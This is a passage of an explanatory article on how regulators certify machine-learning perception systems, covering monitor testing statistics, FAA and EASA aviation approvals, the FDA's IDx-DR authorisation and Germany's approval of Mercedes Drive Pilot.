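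Dividing the target may not save any testing either. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of the network's mistakes, engineers must see it catch about 300 mistakes without missing one. If the network makes one mistake per 1,000 hours, collecting that many takes 300,000 hours. Testing the complete system directly against a limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour would take just as long. Engineers can save time by provoking mistakes in simulation, but then they have to show that these resemble the mistakes the network will make in service.

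### What authorities have approved

The FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that the company's small network for cruising altitude meets the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the company chose this function partly because it is not critical. The network only advises the pilot, and its software is at level D, where a failure has minor effects. The network takes no images as input, so the agreement is not a precedent for certifying perception networks.

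Christensen and colleagues cite work on classifying runway signs as one of several demonstrations that machine learning can fit existing aviation development standards up to level C, though these demonstrations are not approvals. A camera network whose mistake could by itself crash an airliner would be at level A, and neither EASA's current guidance nor the draft industry standard includes a way to approve it.

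Authorities in other industries have approved systems that use learned perception. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, without a doctor interpreting them. It is a class II device, the middle of three risk classes. The main evidence was a trial with 900 patients, in which the system correctly identified about 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and 90 per cent of those without it. This is a statistical guarantee based on held-out data. A missed case can still be found at a later examination.

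In December 2021 Germany's road transport authority approved Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system that could drive on motorways at up to 60 kilometres per hour while the driver did something else. The system used cameras, radar and lidar, and the driver had to take over when prompted. The authority approved it under UN Regulation 157, which requires tests of the vehicle and an audit of the manufacturer's safety evidence. The regulation does not require a proof about the perception networks or assign them a criticality level. Manufacturers set those levels themselves when they apply ISO 26262.
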